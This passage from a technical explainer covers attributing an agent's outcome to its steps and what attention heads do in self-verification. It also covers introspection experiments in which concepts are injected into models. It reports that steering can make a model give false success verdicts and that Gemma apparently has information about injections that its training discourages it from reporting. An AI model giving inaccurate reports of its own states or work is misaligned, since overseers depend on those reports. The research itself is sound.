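|---|---|---|
| First irrelevant step | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Second irrelevant step | −0.05 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When each rerun uses new random draws, the first irrelevant step looks exactly as important as the retrieval. Reusing the original draws distinguishes the two, but a measured effect of zero still doesn't prove that a step is irrelevant. In one run in ten, the tool call takes the opposite value to the retrieval. The outcome is then 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns, because the retrieval's direct effect and its indirect effect through the tool call cancel out.

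In 60 simulated runs, Shah's rule always chose the tool call, while choosing the step with the largest effect under reused draws gave the retrieval in 52. Mahale considers both answers reasonable, because the first identifies where the outcome became settled and the second identifies the step that affected it most. The runs used an artificial chain, and Mahale has not yet tested the methods on a working agent.

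Fresh sampling has this problem because it compares new runs with a single recorded outcome. Bogdan and colleagues instead compare two sets of new continuations, one with the original sentence and one without it. In Mahale's chain, that comparison would give both irrelevant steps an effect of 0. It would give the retrieval an effect of 0.90, because the outcome averages 0.95 with the retrieval's original value and 0.05 with the other value. The comparison requires more sampling, and it measures a step's usual effect rather than its effect in this run.

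### Cost and access

| Method | Computation | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads | One pass over the trace | Attention weights |
| Masking | One pass per sentence | Control over attention inside the model |
| Adding or removing components | One pass per component | The probability the model gives to a fixed text |
| Gradients in a small model | Two forward passes and one backward pass | The written record and any small open model |
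| Resampling a sentence | 100 or so continuations per sentence | The ability to continue a partial trace |
| Resampling an agent's step | Many reruns of the remaining steps | The model, and tools that researchers can reset |

Resampling takes by far the most computation. Resampling every sentence of an average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' data would take about 14,400 continuations. If each were half as long as the trace, the model would generate about 30 million tokens. In Liu and colleagues' tests with Granite, removal took an average of 41 passes and 12.9 seconds per question, while their gradient method took 2.8 seconds.

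Many companies offer their models only through an interface that doesn't expose attention weights or gradients. A small open model can stand in for the original, but Liu and colleagues stress that the result describes evidence in the written record, not what happened inside the model that acted. Resampling can work through such an interface, but Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools because a real refund or file deletion can't simply be repeated. Reusing random draws is even harder. Mahale cites a test in which 1,000 requests with the same prompt and random sampling turned off produced 80 different answers because server load affected the arithmetic.

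Examining receiver heads takes little enough compute to do on every trace, which is partly why Bogdan and colleagues recommend them. Researchers could use them to choose which sentences to resample, but with a correlation of 0.22, a short list chosen this way would probably miss many of the sentences that matter.

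## How models check their own work

Reasoning models often write sentences that check their earlier work. In Bogdan and colleagues' traces, these sentences received a lot of attention but rarely changed the final answer. Written checks are one of several things researchers call self-reflection, and attention would play a different role in each.

### Three kinds of self-reflection

| Kind | Example in a coding agent | What attention would have to do |
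|---|---|---|
| Written critique | It notes that it forgot to search for other uses of a function, and rereads the note on its next attempt | Carry the content of the note to the next decision |
| Internal check | It compares the date its code returned with the date the test expects | Bring the expected date to the place where the model judges the result |
| Report on an internal state | Asked whether it meant to rename a function, it answers from what it had computed at that moment | Bring earlier internal vectors to the answer, including information that isn't in the text |

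Judging one's work and acting on the judgement are also separate abilities. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models assess and regulate their own processing, calls them monitoring and control. Monitoring includes judging uncertainty, performance or progress. Control uses those judgements to plan, choose a strategy or shift effort. An agent may have one without the other. It might represent an edit as doubtful and submit it anyway, or rewrite a correct edit because the prompt asked for a revision. Liu and colleagues note that papers often use "metacognition" for any prompt that makes a model reflect on and revise its output, which fits the psychological meaning only loosely.

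### Checking a result against a target

The most detailed evidence about an internal check comes from *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. Lee, Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on CountDown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. In the paper's example, it has to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The training rewarded correct answers in the right format, and the model came to write every solution as a series of attempts, each followed by a verdict.

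| Attempt | Result the model wrote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | not 28 |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | not 28 |
| 40 × 14 / 20 | 28 | this works |

The first result is wrong, since 40 − 14 − 20 is 6, but the verdict is still right. The check that Lee and colleagues studied compares the written result with the target and doesn't test the arithmetic that produced it.

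Because the verdict always comes at a predictable place, researchers could examine the model's vectors just before it. In most layers, a probe could detect with over 90 percent accuracy whether the model had found a solution. Adding the probe's direction to the residual stream could produce a false verdict. In one example, the target was 46, but the model reached 52 and output a verdict of success.

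The probe then helped them find parts of the feed-forward blocks that contribute to the verdict. Each unit in these blocks computes an activation

m = f(g · x) × (u · x)

and adds m times a fixed vector to the residual stream. Here x is the vector at the current position, g and u are the unit's learned weights, and f passes large positive numbers almost unchanged but turns large negative ones into values near zero. Lee and colleagues selected the 50 units in each layer whose fixed vectors pointed most strongly toward "solution found". Many of these vectors raise the scores of words such as "success" and "correctly". Switching off the selected units in the second half of the model made it less certain about correct solutions, but "this works" usually remained the likeliest verdict.

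The model also has to bring the target number to the position where it gives its verdict. Lee and colleagues looked for attention heads that gave at least 10 percent of their attention to the target when the model had just written a correct result. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 did so, and all but one were in the first 22 of its 36 layers. The feed-forward units that affect the verdict are mostly in the second half of the layers, so these heads could supply them with the result of the comparison.

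To test this, the researchers took 300 problems that the model had solved and recognised as solved, and disabled the 33 heads whenever the model was due to give a verdict. They counted the intervention as a success if the model failed to recognise its solution within 100 tokens, and it succeeded almost every time. The model marked correct solutions as wrong and kept trying new combinations, and the activation of most of the selected feed-forward units fell to around zero or below. As a control, they disabled 33 randomly chosen heads and averaged the results over five random draws.

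To find a smaller set, they ranked the 33 heads by how strongly each one's output weights would activate the feed-forward units. Disabling the top three, all in layer 17, was again almost always enough to disable the check. As a control, they disabled three random heads, repeating the draw five times. When they used other rankings, they had to disable more heads to disable the check completely.

| How the heads were ranked | Heads needed |
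|---|---|
| Effect on 200 feed-forward units | 3 |
| Effect on 300 feed-forward units | 12 |
| Effect on 50 feed-forward units | 15 |
| Attention to the target number | 8 |
| Similarity of the head's output to the probe | 17 |

Ranking heads by attention alone did well. The eight heads it gave include two of the three in the smallest set, so on this task the attention weights at the right moment point to heads that matter. Getting the set down to three depends on a favourable choice of ranking.

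This ablation doesn't show that the effect came from the heads' attention to the target. Masking only the target number in these heads would test that. The 300 problems also included only correct solutions, so it is unclear whether the heads also help the model reject wrong results. Without the heads, the model may just default to "not", the verdict it gives most often. It responded to each false "not" by searching further, so its control seems to have kept working while its monitoring failed.

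### Why the check isn't a general one

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, after showing it five solved CountDown problems. They lowered the attention threshold to 5 percent because the prompt was longer, and 552 of the 1,920 heads passed it. Disabling a smaller set of 351 heads worked better. But disabling the heads usually only delayed the correct verdict. The model would mark a correct solution as wrong and then write, for example, "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." With the original threshold of 10 percent, the model failed outright in 0.4 percent of cases and corrected itself in another 25 percent.

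Lee and colleagues take the corrections as a sign of a larger checking circuit, but there may be a simpler reason. They disabled the heads only when a verdict was due, so the heads may have been working again by the time the model wrote "Wait". The solution and the target were both still in the context, so the model had a second chance to compare them. The intervention was also much less selective than in the small model, because it disabled 351 heads, nearly a fifth of the total.

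Before its CountDown training, the 3-billion-parameter model already depended on the 33 heads, but less on the final three. Training seems to have concentrated an existing mechanism in fewer heads.

These attention heads are a necessary part of one check in one trained model. They look up a number that the prompt supplies, much as retrieval heads look up a passcode. Lee and colleagues distinguish such checks from those that rely on general knowledge, and expect the latter to involve other components. A coding agent could use similar heads to compare the date its code returns with the date in a test. But when it has to judge whether an edit will break a file it hasn't opened, the context contains no target for a head to attend to.

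### Reporting an injected concept

A model's reports about its internal states are hard to test, because it can produce a plausible account of its thoughts from its training data. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) put a known concept into Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey recorded a model's internal state after a request to talk about a word such as "bread", subtracted the average state for other words, and added the resulting vector to the residual stream in a new conversation. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one.

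With the injection at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected it and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. In successful trials, the model reported the injection before it had mentioned the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. The result depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had detected the injection.

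Another of Lindsey's experiments more closely resembles an agent reviewing its past actions. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey replaced its reply with an unrelated word, then asked whether the model had meant to say that word. Normally the model called the word an accident. If Lindsey had added the vector for that word before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding the vector after the reply had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on what it had computed before the reply, and in a standard transformer only attention can carry that information to later tokens.

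Lindsey speculates that some attention heads may compare a reply with what the model had been about to say. The paper also proposes that some heads retrieve injected concepts while others retrieve ordinary text. Lindsey didn't measure attention or intervene on it.

### Looking for the mechanism

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemma 3 27B could detect 500 injected concepts, and traced detection mainly to the feed-forward blocks. Disabling any one attention layer had very little effect. Replacing the output of the feed-forward block in layer 45 with its average from runs without an injection lowered the detection rate from 39.0 to 24.2 percent.

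The researchers next used an existing approximation of the feed-forward blocks that splits their activity into separate features. Some features in the later layers push the model toward answering "No". An injected concept activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which together suppress these "No" features. When the researchers restored the suppressed features to their usual level, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent.

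By contrast, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found a clear role for attention. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens in the prompt, or made no change, and the model had to answer with the right label or "none". The text was identical in every case, so only the model's internal state could reveal the answer.

Two groups of heads affected the answer. Zou and colleagues call the first group, 32 heads in the middle layers, gate heads because copying their outputs between runs with and without an injection changed how often the model reported any position. The second group, one or two router heads in a later layer, affected which position the model named. To separate these roles, the researchers started from a run without an injection. They copied in the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and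 the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at a different position. The table also shows how well the models did without any copying.

| Model | Right position named | "None" when nothing was injected | After copying: gate heads' position named | After copying: router heads' position named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% | 3% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% | 3% | 38% |
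| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% | 5% | 40% |

The models named the router heads' position about ten times as often as the gate heads' position. But these results come from copying the heads' whole outputs, which combine attention weights with values. In a further experiment, Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one position and directly changed the router heads' attention weights to redirect them to another. The second position's label became the most common answer in all three models, although the effect was weaker and less consistent in Gemma. This intervention supports a role for attention weights in this kind of report, a role Lindsey had only proposed.

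A heat map of the router heads would still be easy to misread, because when a token is injected, the heads attend more to the token right after it. That next token's vector now contains the injected information.

Attention also helps explain why the models located some concepts more accurately than others. The concepts they located well changed the gate heads' keys by only 8 to 22 percent more than the other concepts did, but the heads' queries responded to those changes 20 to 80 percent more strongly. This comparison is correlational, and Zou and colleagues haven't yet tested whether changing the match between queries and keys changes what the models report.

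The two studies probably disagree about attention because they set different tasks. In Lindsey's procedure, which Macar, Yang and colleagues adapted, the injected vector is still present while the model answers. The feed-forward blocks can detect it at the answer's position, so attention isn't strictly needed. In Zou and colleagues' task, the vector is at an earlier position, so attention has to carry the information to the answer. Disabling one attention layer at a time could also miss a mechanism that, like the gate heads, is spread over several layers.

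### How much the reports can tell

Zou and colleagues selected the 300 concepts that each model located most accurately, so their success rates are higher than they would be for typical concepts. Accuracy also varied with the labels. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 4 of 30 runs without an injection.

A model may also detect that something has changed without being able to tell what. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found this in large open models, which often made up the content of the injected concept. An agent may therefore correctly report that something is wrong but misidentify the problem.

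The wording of the prompt can greatly change the result. In the cached-text test by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the document that helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B detect injections lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, where chance is 50 percent. A model's failure to report an internal state is therefore weak evidence that it has no access to that state.

Macar, Yang and colleagues found that removing the residual-stream direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised its detection of injections from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. The model apparently has information about the injection that its training discourages it from reporting. The N-back task showed a similar gap between internal information and answers.

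None of these experiments had a model report its own attention. Normandale and colleagues propose a test of such reports but do not run it in their paper. Researchers would look for an internal variable that represents what the model is attending to, change it, and see whether the model's priorities and its report both shift as predicted.

### Whether written critiques change later actions

An agent can use written critiques without access to hidden states, because it can reread them like any other text. Shinn and colleagues introduced an influential example, Reflexion, in 2023. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, it combines an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that judges the attempt, and a written reflection on the outcome. The agent then tries again with the reflection in its context. Part of the monitoring can come from outside the model, for example from a failed software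 test.

A second attempt may succeed because the agent had another try or learned from the evaluator's verdict, rather than because of the reflection's content. Replacing the reflection with an equally long one from an unrelated task could test this. If the agent then acted the same way, the content of the original would have made little difference.

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out interventions of this general kind, altering the past experience supplied to agents in four frameworks, using 13 models and nine environments. The agents consistently depended on raw experience but often ignored or misinterpreted condensed experience, even when it was the only experience provided. Reflexion's notes are condensed experience, so this is a reason to doubt that agents generally act on the content of such notes.

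Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why agents may not use condensed experience: it may leave out too much, the model's internal processing may suppress it, and the model may already know enough to do the task without it. Attention could be involved in the second, but even an agent that attends strongly to a note may fail to use it.

Some reflections contain nothing the model can use. *ReFlect* (2026) reports a pilot study in which a Qwen and a Llama model each attempted 60 problems from six domains. At least 90 percent of the reflections were boilerplate, such as statements that the model had found no contradictions and would continue. Reflection changed the approach in none of Llama's runs and one of Qwen's, where Qwen replaced a wrong answer with a different wrong answer. Reflection also made the text 30 to 60 percent longer, which used up space the models needed for the task. With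 so few problems, the true rate of course correction could be several percent, but it would still be low.

Asking a model to revise its answer doesn't reliably help. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave five models and a group of people the same questions twice, showing them their first answers the second time. On multiple-choice maths questions, people's average accuracy rose from 83.0 to 88.0 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 82.9 to 81.5 percent, and DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 94.8 to 95.3 percent. For four of the five models, revising was statistically indistinguishable from answering again. When asked to guess the rating that went with a film review, all five models made larger errors after revising, while people's error fell by 18 percent.

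Tao and colleagues say this happens because a model's first answer contains no new information about the right one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the people improved without new information either. Checking can also help without outside information when it is easier than finding the answer, as in CountDown. The study tested single questions without feedback, whereas an agent like Reflexion's may learn from its evaluator that the first attempt failed.

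Improving a model's critique of its own work may help little unless the critique leads to a suitable action. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova (2026) examined the parts of a reflection procedure for forecasting armed conflict separately. Structured diagnostic questions did no better than free-form reflection, with F1 scores of 0.296 and 0.297. Giving the model a full list of types of uncertainty, but only one generic action to take in response, raised F1 by 0.008, which could be due to chance. Nemkova considers linking each type of uncertainty to its own action more promising, though this still needs larger tests. A coding agent designed this way might search for other uses of a function when it is unsure what depends on it, and run the tests when it is unsure whether its edit works.
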